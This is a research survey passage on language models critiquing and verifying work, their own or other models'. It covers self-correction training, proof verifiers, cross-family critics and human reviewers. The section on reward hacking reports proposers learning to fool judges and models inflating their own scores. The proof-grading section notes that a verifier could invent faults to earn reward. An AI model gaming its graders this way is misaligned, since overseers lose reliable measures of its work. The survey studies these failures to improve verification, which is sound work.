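Researchers can also reward the correction or the verdict directly. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) started with a Gemini model that solved 52.6% of competition mathematics problems on its first attempt and 41.4% after being asked to correct any error. They first fine-tuned it on recorded corrections. As training continued, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of the original model's errors but worse at correcting its own current errors. A critic trained on a proposer's earlier errors can therefore become worse at correcting the proposer's current ones.

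They then used reinforcement learning on the model's own pairs of attempts, with an extra reward for turning a wrong answer into a right one. The second attempt now improved accuracy, and its net effect rose by 15.6 percentage points. Fewer false rejections accounted for 14.4 of those points, as the share of problems on which the model changed a right answer to a wrong one fell from 15.8% to 1.4%. About one point came from fixing more wrong answers.

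In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) rewarded three small Qwen2.5 models only for correctly judging their own solutions. Half of the solutions were right and half were wrong, and a verdict earned a reward when it matched the answer key. For comparison, the researchers trained the same models only to solve problems. The table shows how accurately each version judged solutions written by another model.

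| Model | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Models reliably became better judges when trained to judge, but not when trained to solve. The models trained to judge also solved about as many problems as those trained to solve, and the largest did so with about a quarter of the tokens. For the largest model, though, both kinds of training improved judgment by nearly the same amount, so the advantage of training to judge may shrink as models grow.

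This training probably didn't teach the critic to catch errors the model makes every time, because Chen, Wang and colleagues discarded problems on which every sampled answer was wrong. They also used the trained 1.5B model's verdicts to adjust a vote over its own samples, but this added little. Accuracy rose by between 0 and 3.4 points on four tests, and the 3.4-point gain came from a single problem on a test of 30.

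### One model that writes and grades proofs

The best evidence that one model can serve as both proposer and critic comes from *DeepSeekMath-V2*, in which Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at DeepSeek trained a model to write mathematical proofs in ordinary language and to grade them. A proof often has no final answer to compare with a key, so the critic has to follow the argument.

Before this training, the proof generator was better at fixing flaws in its proofs than at finding them. When the researchers asked it to write a proof and analyse it in one reply, it tended to call the proof correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. It could improve the proof once it had the verifier's comments.

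The training had four parts.

1. **The verifier.** Mathematicians graded model-written proofs of contest problems: 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for minor errors or gaps, and 0 for a fatal flaw. The verifier learned to list a proof's faults and give a grade. Its reward was 1 minus the distance between its grade and the human one.
2. **The meta-verifier.** A verifier could earn the full reward by giving a flawed proof the right grade while inventing the faults. Mathematicians therefore graded the verifier's reports as well, and a second model learned from those grades to check whether the reported faults existed and justified the grade. The verifier's reward was then multiplied by this model's mark. The average mark rose from 0.85 to 0.96 with no loss of accuracy in the grades, though the meta-verifier itself awarded those marks.
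3. **The generator.** It wrote a proof followed by an assessment of that proof, and the verifier graded the proof.
4. **Alternation.** Each round improved the verifier first and then used its weights as the starting point for the generator. The next verifier started from a model that combined both skills, and it trained on the new generator's proofs, whose faults were harder to find.

For a reply in the required format, the generator's reward was

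R = 0.76 s + 0.24 (1 − |s′ − s|) m,

where s is the verifier's grade for the proof, s′ is the grade the generator gave itself, and m is the meta-verifier's mark for the self-assessment. The table gives the reward when m is 1.

| Verifier's grade | Generator grades itself 0 | Generator grades itself 0.5 | Generator grades itself 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
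| 1 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 1 |

The generator receives some reward for reporting that its proof failed, but none for claiming that a failed proof succeeded. A good proof still receives far more reward than an accurate report of a bad one, so the generator does best by finding and fixing faults before it submits.

Grading by hand became slow as the faults grew subtler. In the last two rounds, the verifier instead analysed each proof several times, and the meta-verifier checked the faults it reported. A proof received a low grade if enough confirmed reports supported that grade, and a 1 if the analyses revealed no genuine fault. Unclear cases could be dropped or sent to experts.

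The loop therefore had several outside signals. People graded the proofs that trained the first verifier, graded the reports that trained the meta-verifier, and checked a sample of the automatic labels. The generator's critic during training was also a separate model, but only weakly independent, because the generator started from the verifier's weights. The reward for honesty measures how well the generator's assessment of its own proof agrees with the verifier's. If both miss a fault, both score the proof 1 and the generator collects the full reward. Repeated analysis helps only with faults the verifier sometimes notices. If each analysis has an independent 5% chance of noticing a fault, 64 of them will all miss it about 4% of the time. If the chance is zero, they will always miss it, and the flawed proof will enter the training data labeled as correct.

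The finished generator both wrote and checked proofs by itself. For each of the hardest problems, it wrote 64 proofs, analysed each one 64 times, and revised the best to fix the reported faults. It repeated this until a proof passed all 64 analyses, for up to 16 rounds. Human experts then graded the top proofs. The model fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and four of the six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90.

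The agreement between the model's verdicts and the experts' is more relevant here than the scores. The proofs of the fully solved problems passed all 64 analyses, and on the other problems the model typically identified the real faults in its own proofs. A model with a large blind spot for its own errors would have approved more wrong proofs. But there were only 24 problems, similar in kind to the training problems, and Shao and colleagues do not compare how often the model accepted proofs that experts graded as wrong before and after training. Their other evidence, that proofs of Olympiad shortlist problems improved over up to eight self-checked attempts, relies on grades from their own verifier.

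### When the critic's approval is the reward

The same loop can go wrong if no outside signal corrects the critic. In reward hacking, a model's score on the measure it is optimising keeps rising while the quality the measure stands for stalls or falls.

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) reports that a model's scores for its own work can diverge from human scores without any further training. GPT-3.5 revised 23 college application essays over five rounds and scored them using a written rubric. Three people graded each version by the same rubric. The model's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. GPT-4 showed a milder form of the problem.

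Pan and colleagues suggest that the author and judge exploited the same shortcuts because they were the same model. In their controls, the conversation history seemed to matter at least as much. Another copy of GPT-3.5 that saw one essay at a time gave scores close to the human ones. When the author and judge saw different numbers of earlier drafts, the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores was no longer statistically significant. The weights were the same in every case, so giving the judge a fresh context would probably have prevented much of the score inflation.

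Training pushes a model to satisfy its own judgment more strongly than a few rounds of comments do. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3-4B answer school mathematics problems and judge its answers without a key, then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted. The model had to answer without its usual reasoning, which kept its accuracy low and left many wrong answers that it could mistakenly accept. After two rounds, it accepted 94% of its answers, up from 72%, but still got only about 20% right. The share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 65% to 91%. Acceptance did not inflate when Zhou instead rewarded answers that matched the key.

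A proposer can learn to exploit a critic's errors without sharing its weights. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small Qwen2.5 models against fixed judges in 12 pairings. Acceptance rose in all 11 pairings where it was recorded, while average accuracy on new problems never rose by more than four points. With the answer key as the reward, the larger model gained about five. By the end of training, a Qwen judge the same size as that model accepted 98% of its wrong answers, a Llama judge twice that size accepted 91%, and a 7B Qwen judge accepted 54%. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training were generally fooled less. Any regular false acceptance can be enough for the proposer to learn to exploit, since training reinforces whatever passes, and a critic with the proposer's own blind spots accepts some of its errors from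 the start.

Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself is no safer. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that rewarding a model for matching its own most common answer drives it towards that answer, whether or not it is right. A small amount of outside information may help a lot, though. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), accuracy eventually collapsed while the reward from the model's own evaluations kept rising. Giving the evaluator true answers for 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse.

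### Checking by a different route

Zhou also found a way to make the critic much harder to fool. Telling it to recompute the answer and reject when unsure left it accepting 71.9% of wrong answers. When it had to write down an answer of its own before comparing, it accepted 1.2%. If the critic's answer does not depend on the proposer's, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same error, so

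false acceptance rate ≤ 1 − a,

where a is the critic's accuracy on the problems that the proposer got wrong.

In this experiment, *a* was about 0.93. The model got 20% of the problems right as a proposer without reasoning but could solve nearly all of them as a critic, so most of the proposer's errors occurred because it wasn't allowed to reason. When a proposer has already reasoned as well as it can, *a* will be much lower on the errors that remain. On programming problems, committing to an answer first made a 1.7B critic slightly worse, because its own solutions were mostly wrong. Zhou also notes that strongly correlated errors would weaken the protection.

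*BiVerify* (Zou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also changes how the model checks answers, using prompts and tools rather than training. A backward check tests whether the final answer satisfies the conditions of the problem, and a forward check goes through the solution claim by claim. The model revises any answer that fails either check. Across seven model settings and 170 competition problems, the method raised average accuracy from 45.6% to 65.7%. It corrected 40.3% of the wrong answers and made 4.1% of the right ones wrong.

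Forward checks alone corrected 210 answers, and the two routes together corrected 261 without spoiling any more. Two routes through the same model therefore miss partly different errors. But both could call programs for algebra and logical constraints, so this is not intrinsic self-critique. Of the three models tested with reasoning both off and on, two gained less with it on. GPT-5.4 mini rose from 22.9% to 70.6% with reasoning off and from 50.6% to 66.5% with it on. DeepSeek's Flash model rose from 44.1% to 71.2% with reasoning off and stayed at 88.8% with it on. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gained more with reasoning on (8.3 points) than with it off (4.7 points). For some models, then, the method may partly duplicate what their reasoning mode already does.

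Almost all of this evidence comes from mathematics, where answers are easy to grade. Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, used a task closer to planning, with many possible answers and several rules to satisfy at once. Eight models, including OpenAI's o3, had to write original trick questions, each with one right answer and a tempting wrong one. Only 59 of 256 first attempts were valid. After being told which questions had failed, the models explained why and tried again. Of the retries that failed, 85% failed in the same way as before, and the models marketed for their reasoning improved no more than the others. Some of that repetition would happen by chance if one rule caused most of the failures. The language models that graded the questions also agreed only moderately with human graders. Even so, the models often explained a fault and then repeated it.

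## Critics from a different model family

If a model's blind spots come from its training, a critic from another developer should have different ones. The leaderboard results suggest they differ only partly, because models from different developers often give the same wrong answer. A more direct test keeps the proposer's work fixed and changes only the critic. But a new critic is usually also better or worse at the task, and a better critic catches more errors whatever its family.

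### Verifier gain

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measure what a critic adds by its verifier gain, the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the proposer's accuracy. If the proposer is right with probability p, and the critic accepts a share T of right answers and a share F of wrong ones,

gain = pT / (pT + (1 − p)F) − p.

Suppose 60 of 100 answers are right. A critic that accepts 90% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones accepts 54 right and 24 wrong, so about 69% of the accepted answers are correct, a gain of 9 points over the original 60%. If the critic accepts only 30% of the wrong answers, it accepts 54 right and 12 wrong, so about 82% are correct, a gain of 22 points.

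The gain depends on the ratio of T to F, so it doesn't measure how many right answers the critic rejects. A critic that accepts 45% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones also gains 9 points, but it rejects 33 right answers instead of 6. The gain also depends on the proposer's accuracy. The critic that gains 22 points on a proposer with 60% accuracy gains only 3 on one with 95%, because the more accurate proposer makes few errors to remove.

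Lu and colleagues use the gain to forecast the result of rejection sampling, in which the proposer keeps trying until the critic accepts an answer. They ran this loop for 144 pairs of models, and the forecast fitted the results better with up to ten attempts per problem than with up to three. As in the GPT-4 planning loop, though, a critic that sees enough attempts will eventually accept a wrong one. If the proposer always solves 60 of the 100 problems and never solves the other 40, accuracy will stay at 60%, despite the stricter critic's gain of 22 points. To benefit from the critic, the user has to discard the rejected answers or pass those problems to someone else.

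### Checking itself, its own family and other families

Lu and colleagues tested 37 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families. The nine benchmarks included Sudoku, logic puzzles, school mathematics, general knowledge and graduate-level science. Each critic received a problem and an answer, reasoned about them, and judged the answer correct or incorrect.

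Models gained least from checking their own answers, somewhat more from checking answers from other models in their family, and most from checking answers from other families. Models that were better at solving the problems accepted more of the wrong answers from themselves or their family, but slightly fewer of those from other families.

To see whether similarity explained this, Lu and colleagues converted solutions from 12 of the models into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and compared each proposer's embeddings with the critic's. Critics accepted more wrong answers when their solutions were more similar to the proposer's, both within and across families. Across families, the gain also fell significantly as similarity rose.

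Reasoning training made the contrast stronger. It raised the average accuracy of the Qwen2.5 models by 8.2% and of the Qwen3 models by 35.4%. The trained models accepted more of their own wrong answers and gained less from self-checking than the untrained versions, but they were much better at critiquing other families' answers. Lu and colleagues suggest that these models already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of Llama 3's and Qwen2.5's. Once a model has fixed the errors it can detect, most of the errors left for a second check are ones it can't detect.

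Gains were also larger on mathematics, Sudoku and logic puzzles than on factual questions. A completed Sudoku is easy to check without knowing how to solve it, but confirming a fact about chemistry takes the same knowledge as stating it. Even on tasks that were easier to check, models gained little from checking themselves.

Part of the advantage of cross-family checking over self-checking arises because the proposer changes as well as its relationship to the critic. A model with 90% accuracy can add at most 10 points by checking its own answers, but up to 50 by checking those of a model with 50% accuracy. Comparing false acceptance rates avoids this ceiling but has another problem, because a strong model's errors may be hard for any critic to find.

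The study is further limited because it includes no leading commercial model and counts the base and trained versions of a model as different families. Embeddings also capture the wording and topic of a solution, so two solutions can have similar embeddings without containing the same mistake. A second measure, based on the probability the critic assigned to the proposer's text, gave a result in the same direction as the embeddings.

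### Errors that are hard for every critic

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, examined how much the proposer's strength matters. They used 14 open models and GPT-4o as both proposers and critics, in every combination, on more than 4,000 problems. Critics rejected far fewer of the wrong answers when the proposer was stronger. When GPT-4o filtered the answers of Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 2 27B, the accuracy gap between them shrank by 75.7%, partly because the smaller model's errors were easier to spot. A strong model that passes many of its own errors may therefore do so more because they are hard to spot than because it made them.

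The critic's own problem-solving ability helped too, but how much depended on the difficulty of the problem. On medium-difficulty problems, better solvers were steadily better critics. On easy problems, extra ability made little difference, and on hard ones it helped only above a certain level.

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that checking one's own work has a separate effect. Six small open models answered questions about medical images, such as which organ a scan shows. Each model then judged only the wrong answers from all six, in a fresh context and without knowing which model had written each one. This produced 122,364 judgments.

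The researchers fitted a regression with separate terms for how lenient each critic was overall, how readily critics accepted each proposer's errors, and whether the critic was judging its own error. The last term was positive and significant for all six models. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.32 to 8.53 times as high when the answer was the critic's own. A critic that accepts half of comparable errors by other models would therefore accept 70% to 90% of its own.

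Critics could show the same pattern if they favoured their own answers whether right or wrong, so Jin and colleagues also ran a test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The critics favoured their own answers in both groups, but by an average of 7 percentage points more when the answers were wrong. The difference ranged from 26 points more for Gemma-4 to 7 points less for Phi-4, and this result is less certain than the main finding.

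Shared misreadings of the images probably explain much of the effect. When the models answered again without seeing their earlier wrong answers, 79% of the new answers repeated the error or were compatible with it. In a separate scoring, 8% were correct.

These critics were weak, accepting an average of 71% of their own wrong answers, and the effect may be smaller in stronger models. The experiment also compares individual models rather than model families, and two of the six, Gemma-4 and MedGemma, are from Google.

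*PROVE* (2026), another study of medical images, includes a stronger model. All four of its critics were worst at judging their own answers. The AUROC for detecting wrong answers was 0.726 when models checked themselves and 0.821 when another model checked them, but that outside critic was GPT-5.4, the best of the four. GPT-5.4 reached 0.801 on its own answers, while the other three reached only about 0.64 to 0.65. Some of the improvement from 0.726 to 0.821 therefore comes from replacing weak critics with a strong one.

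### One review from each of two models

Developers often have time for two reviews and must choose between running one model twice and using two models. Song tested this choice on 30 texts by Claude Opus 4.6: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each text contained five planted errors, 150 in all. The reviewers were Claude, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash. Song ran each of ten review conditions three times per text, for 900 sessions.

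The F1 score in the table combines the share of planted errors a review found with the share of its objections that matched a planted error.

| Reviewer | What it saw | Planted errors found | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, same session | The conversation | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Claude, second pass in the same session | The conversation and its first review | 22.7% | 21.7% |
| Claude, fresh context | Text only | 27.1% | 28.6% |
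| Claude, fresh context | Text and original request | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | Text only | 39.8% | 32.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | Text and original request | 38.4% | 32.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Text only | 29.3% | 29.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Text and original request | 24.9% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Text only | 23.9% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Text and original request | 20.0% | 24.0% |

Only the second pass differed significantly from fresh-context review, and it was worse. In that pass, Claude was told that something might have been missed and was asked to check again from the beginning. This resembles adversarial re-prompting, which often produces more objections but not better ones.

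Fresh-context review had almost no advantage over review in the same session. Song's earlier preprint reported a clear advantage, but it tested only the first of three runs, and the later runs did not repeat it. This need not contradict Khullar and colleagues' finding that GPT-5 rated its own patches far more accurately in a fresh context. The models in that study judged work they had just produced, while Song planted the errors afterwards, so Claude had not already reasoned in favour of them.

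In the main comparison, one fresh-context review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), while two by Claude found 64 (42.7%). Claude's first review found 56 errors. Adding a second Claude review found eight more, while adding the GPT-5.4 review instead found 29 more. The difference of 14 percentage points between the pairs has a 95% confidence interval of 6.7 to 22.0.

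On the 29 texts with no failed session, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors, nearly as many as the 82 found by the mixed pair. The difference of 4.1 percentage points could be due to chance (interval −2.1 to 10.3). The experiment therefore gives good reason to replace a second Claude review with one by GPT-5.4, but much weaker reason to keep the remaining Claude review.

Song also measured the overlap between two reviews by dividing the number of errors both found by the number at least one found. Overlap was 41.2% for the mixed pair in the main comparison. Over all runs, it averaged 52.2% between two fresh-context Claude reviews and 46.1% between Claude and GPT-5.4. Fresh-context and same-session reviews by Claude overlapped by 59.9%, so using a new session had less effect on which errors were found than using a different model did.

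The two models' misses were still correlated. If they had been independent, the two reviews in the main comparison would have had about 54 missed errors in common, but they had 65. GPT-5.4 found 62.5% of the errors that Claude had found and only 31% of those that Claude had missed. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the share of errors found by at least one reviewer from 56.7% to 58.0%.

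Changing the model helped with some kinds of error more than others. GPT-5.4 found 53% of the contradictions within a text when it also saw the original request, compared with 37% for Claude in a fresh context. For missing features, the rates were almost the same, at 21% and 19%.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weak outside critic, found fewer errors than Claude did in a fresh context, with or without the original request. Outside critics also raised false alarms because of gaps in their knowledge. In 136 cases, they objected that a tool or feature from the proposer's developer did not exist. A proposer that accepted such an objection would remove a correct step from its plan.

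Several problems with the data limit what the experiment can show. Claude's 360 reviews have no raw output because another Claude session transcribed them into files. Song excluded one run after finding 92% of its descriptions inside the script that wrote those files, and also excluded 14 failed sessions by outside critics. A program matched objections to errors partly by shared keywords, and nobody checked the matches by hand. The answer key was in Korean, but 20 of Claude's 30 fresh-context reviews in the first run were in English, so the program may have missed some of Claude's correct objections.

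The errors were also planted. Claude would probably miss more of its own errors, so an outside critic could be more valuable than Song found. A partial check on older data, where GPT-4 and Llama 2 had made real errors, gave no sign of this. Replacing one of two same-model reviews with one by Claude 3 Opus changed the share of faulty answers detected by 0.5 percentage points, well within chance.

### Difference or ability

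A study of laboratory robots suggests that a critic from a different model family helps little unless it is also a good critic. In *Dual-Agent Framework for Cross-Model Verified Translation of Natural-Language Protocols*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) had seven GPT and Llama models turn written laboratory procedures into structured steps, which a program then converted into robot commands. A critic compared the steps with the original procedure and checked for missing steps, wrong quantities and wrong order. If the critic flagged a problem, the proposer tried again, for up to three attempts in total. The researchers ran 30 procedures with each of three critics.

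Accuracy hardly changed for any proposer when GPT-5 or Llama 4 Maverick was the critic. This included GPT-5 checking Llama models and Llama 4 checking GPT models, so using a critic from a different family was not enough to improve accuracy. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the critic, the accuracy of GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 4 Maverick rose from about 0.4 to between 0.7 and 0.8. Choi and colleagues attribute this to Claude's ability to find faults, since the other two critics approved work too readily. GPT-5 was the most accurate proposer in the study but a poor critic, so a model that does a task well may not be good at checking it.

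Choi and colleagues also conclude that feedback works when it comes from another model, but their data support this less well. No Claude model acted as a proposer, so nobody knows whether Claude would have caught its own errors too. GPT-5's initial accuracy was 0.998, so its self-check had almost no errors to find.

In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each write programs for 116 competition problems. Each model then reviewed its own programs and the other model's. The reviewer could not run the code and had to return either the original program or a corrected one.

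| Writer | Reviewer | Programs that passed | Failing drafts fixed | Working drafts broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | None | 71.6% | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 84.5% | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 89.7% | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
| Claude | None | 91.4% | – | – |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 82.8% | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |

GPT-5.5 fixed most of its own failing drafts, so a large part of the benefit of Claude's review did not require a critic from another model family. No pair did better than Claude alone. When Claude reviewed GPT-5.5's drafts, 104 programs passed, compared with 106 when Claude wrote the programs itself. A reviewer that ignored the drafts and solved every problem from scratch would have done about as well.

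When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's drafts, it fixed no more of the failing ones than Claude did, and it broke 13 working ones. In one case it replaced a correct method with one that failed. Xiang and colleagues suggest asking the reviewer to decide whether a change is needed before it writes anything. Their prompt had no such step, so a critic that could only comment might have done less harm. Claude had ten failing drafts, too few to show much about which of its errors an outside critic can find.

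An experiment on fact-checking comes closer to changing the model family while holding ability constant. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) used 300 claims with fixed evidence. Proposers quoted passages for or against a claim, an auditor judged what each quotation established without seeing which side it was supposed to support, and a program worked out the verdict or abstained. The researchers kept Qwen 3.5 27B as the proposer and replaced a Qwen auditor of the same size with Google's Gemma 4 31B. The two models were almost equally accurate as single judges, with 156 and 157 correct verdicts.

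Using an auditor from a different model family did not help. On claims that the Qwen model had got wrong as a single judge and on which the procedure reached a verdict, 24 of 52 verdicts were wrong with the Qwen auditor and 32 of 59 were wrong with the Gemma auditor, though the difference could be chance.

The single judges' errors help explain this. Pavlíček and colleagues measured whether two judges were right and wrong on the same claims, with a correction for accuracy similar to CAPA's. The result was 0.78 for the large Qwen and Gemma models, but 0.52 for Qwen 27B and Qwen 9B. Both large models often answered that there was not enough information, while the 9B model gave a verdict more often. Two models can therefore share errors because they are similarly cautious, even if they share no misconception.

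The most useful auditor for the Qwen 27B judge was another Qwen model, the 9B. Replacing the 27B judge's verdicts with those from a procedure that used this auditor raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, to 186 correct verdicts out of 300. The 9B model on its own also got 186 right. The researchers ran compressed versions of all the models without reasoning, and they had developed the judges' prompt on the 9B model, which may have favoured it.

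### Cross-vendor review in use

Developers have already adopted cross-vendor review. Song points to an OpenAI plugin that lets Claude Code users ask Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to review their work. Xiang and colleagues report that the pairings they see most often are Claude writing with Codex reviewing, and the reverse. Their results suggest that only one of these pairings was worth its cost on competition problems with the model versions tested.

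Song also used the method on about 600 lines of code written for the paper's figures. A fresh Claude session reported 15 issues and the outside model reported six, with four issues reported by both. Only the outside model reported a code path that would crash the program. Nobody independently checked whether the other issues were real, so the higher count doesn't show that Claude was the better reviewer.

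In a security audit of two software libraries, Song compared changing the model with changing the instructions. Three models each reviewed the code as an attacker, a defender and a software architect. Different models with the same role shared an average of 15% of their findings, and the same model in different roles shared 23%. Changing the role therefore produced much of the variety that changing the model did. Nobody checked how many of the findings were genuine, so some of that variety may have come from different mistakes.

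*Viva La Vida* (2026) shows more clearly what an extra critic can prevent. It describes an automated search for a proof of an open mathematical problem, in which a GPT model and a Gemini model were among the checks on each attempt. In three of twelve cases, Gemini approved an attempt that GPT rejected, so a system that relied on Gemini alone would have announced a solution each time. Gemini described one of these attempts as "mathematically rigorous, complete," and a resolution of the open problem.

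GPT approved nothing in any of the twelve cases, so it would have blocked all three of these approvals by itself, although the paper credits the disagreement between the critics. The benefit of using both critics is that the developer didn't have to know beforehand which one was too lenient. The cases can't show whether GPT was discerning or just strict, because testing that would require some correct proofs for it to accept.

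### When another family is worth using

A critic from a different model family is most promising when it is about as capable as the proposer and the proposer already checks its own work carefully. Such a proposer has removed most of the errors it can detect, and the results of Jin and colleagues suggest that it will be unusually likely to accept the rest. The critic should also have a record of catching that proposer's real errors, because having different developers is weak evidence that two models won't fail in the same cases.

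If the outside critic is much stronger than the proposer, its ability may explain the whole gain, and it would be simpler to have it write the plan. If it is weaker, it should be allowed to raise objections but not to rewrite the plan. A developer can test whether the difference in family helps by mixing the proposer's past mistakes with sound plans, then comparing one review from each model with two reviews from the stronger critic. If the mixed pair catches no more mistakes at the same rate of false rejections, the difference in family adds nothing.

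## Human critics compared with model critics

Human review seems the best source of independent criticism because a person shares no weights with the model that wrote the plan, though a reviewer may be in a hurry, may not know the tools involved, or may already have read the model's opinion. When OpenAI compared human and model reviews of code, paid reviewers found fewer bugs than a model did but raised fewer false alarms. On open-ended work such as research proposals, experienced people still judge better than models. There is much less evidence on whether people and models miss the same faults.

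### Models that help people find faults

Early work on model critics aimed to help human reviewers. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models at OpenAI to summarise one aspect of a text and to point out faults in such summaries. In one example, the summary mentions only a medieval kingdom, and the critique is that it should mention Minecraft, the video game in which the story takes place.

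People who saw the model's critiques found about 50% more faults than people who worked alone. In summaries that other people had written to mislead, they found the intended flaw 50% more often.

For every ten faults an unassisted reviewer found, an assisted reviewer reported about 15, of which about ten came straight from the model and five were the reviewer's own. Assisted reviewers may have found fewer faults themselves because the model had already listed the obvious ones, or because they searched less once they had a list; the counts fit both explanations.

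Saunders and colleagues also separated recognising a flaw from stating it. In one of their tasks, the model adds two six-digit numbers. To recognise a wrong sum, it only has to answer yes when asked whether the sum contains an error, but to state the flaw, it must name the wrong digit and correct it. The same model learned to write answers, recognise flaws and state them, so any knowledge it had was available for all three.

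Larger models wrote better critiques of their own summaries, even though the flaws in those summaries were harder to find. But Saunders and colleagues found no clear trend of critiques catching up with the models' yes-or-no verdicts on whether a flaw existed. They concluded that even large models probably have relevant knowledge that their critiques leave out. These models are old, and the gap may have changed. If it persists, a person who reads only the written critique misses some of that knowledge. Asking the model for the probability that the plan has a flaw, as well as a list of flaws, might recover some of it.

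### CriticGPT and paid code reviewers

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) compared human and model reviews of code written by ChatGPT. Their critic, CriticGPT, started from the same checkpoint (a saved set of weights) as the ChatGPT models in the study, so the critic and the proposer belonged to the same model family. The human reviewers were contractors from the group that rated ChatGPT's answers for training. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. They could run the code and look things up in manuals.

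The experiment used two kinds of bug. For the first, contractors inserted a subtle bug into ChatGPT's code and were asked to check that a model critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. The second kind were ChatGPT's own mistakes, which a contractor had noticed during ordinary rating work. Other contractors then compared four critiques at a time without knowing who had written them. They had a description of the known bug and rated, on a seven-point scale, whether each critique had caught it.

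| Reviewer | Serious bugs found | Invented bugs and trivial complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor alone | Fewest | Fewest |
| CriticGPT alone | More | Most |
| Contractor starting from CriticGPT's comments | About as many as CriticGPT alone | In between |

McAleese and colleagues attributed the contractors' weaker results mainly to shorter reviews. Some contractors also lacked knowledge of a particular Python library, and some of the bugs were hard to spot. The contractors were typical of the people who did this work at OpenAI, and the researchers expected that some people could beat the models.

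The false alarms matter because a critic can find more bugs just by complaining more. CriticGPT wrote several critiques of each program and chose the one with the highest value of

reward score + length bonus × number of passages criticised,

where the reward score predicts how highly people would rate the critique. Raising the length bonus made the critiques more complete but added more invented bugs. McAleese and colleagues traced this trade-off for the model alone and found that the combination of contractor and model did better than any setting of the bonus. In the terms of signal detection, the contractors improved the critic's ability to tell real bugs from invented ones and did not just change its threshold for objecting.

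The results provide little evidence about errors that both human and model critics miss. People had inserted the first kind of bug and had already caught the second, so neither set contains ChatGPT mistakes that contractors usually miss. A second critic would be most useful for catching those mistakes.

### Whether people and models find the same faults

The number of faults each critic finds does not show how many they both find. If a person finds 50 of 100 faults and a model finds 70, the two together may find anywhere from 70 to 100. They would find 85 if their misses were independent. In the CriticGPT experiment, adding a human contractor to the model left the number of serious bugs found about the same. The contractors may have found mostly the same bugs as the model, or they may not have looked far beyond its list.

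Peer review of scientific papers allows a more direct comparison, because conferences keep the human reviews. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) describes a study by Wei and colleagues of 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences. Eight models from different families, including Claude, GPT and Gemini, reviewed the papers. The researchers used an automated assessment to determine whether the models mentioned each weakness the human reviewers identified, and checked that assessment against human annotations.

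All eight model reviews together left out 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers raised, so using several model families did not replace the human reviewers' criticisms. However, the analysis didn't count valid weaknesses that the models found and the human reviewers missed. It also needs a human baseline, since a second group of people would leave out some of the first group's points too.

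The models did better on overall ratings. The panel of eight agreed with independent human ratings about as well as 2.4 to 3 human reviewers would. A panel can therefore predict how much people will like a paper without finding all the reasons for their judgement. When the models read each other's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ones. Similarly, copies of Llama in a debate came to agree more without becoming more accurate.

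In *Mind the Blind Spots*, Shin and colleagues (2025) compared which aspects of a paper human reviewers and eight models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek criticised. In the table, precision is the share of a model's criticisms of an aspect that human reviewers also made. Recall is the share of human criticisms of that aspect that the model also made. Two criticisms count as the same if they concern the same aspect. The ranges cover all eight models.

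| Aspect | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Technical validity | 0.907–0.912 | 0.985–1.000 |
| Clarity | 0.397–0.454 | 0.183–0.754 |
| Impact | 0.169–0.236 | 0.376–0.630 |
| Novelty | 0.235–0.833 | 0.006–0.106 |

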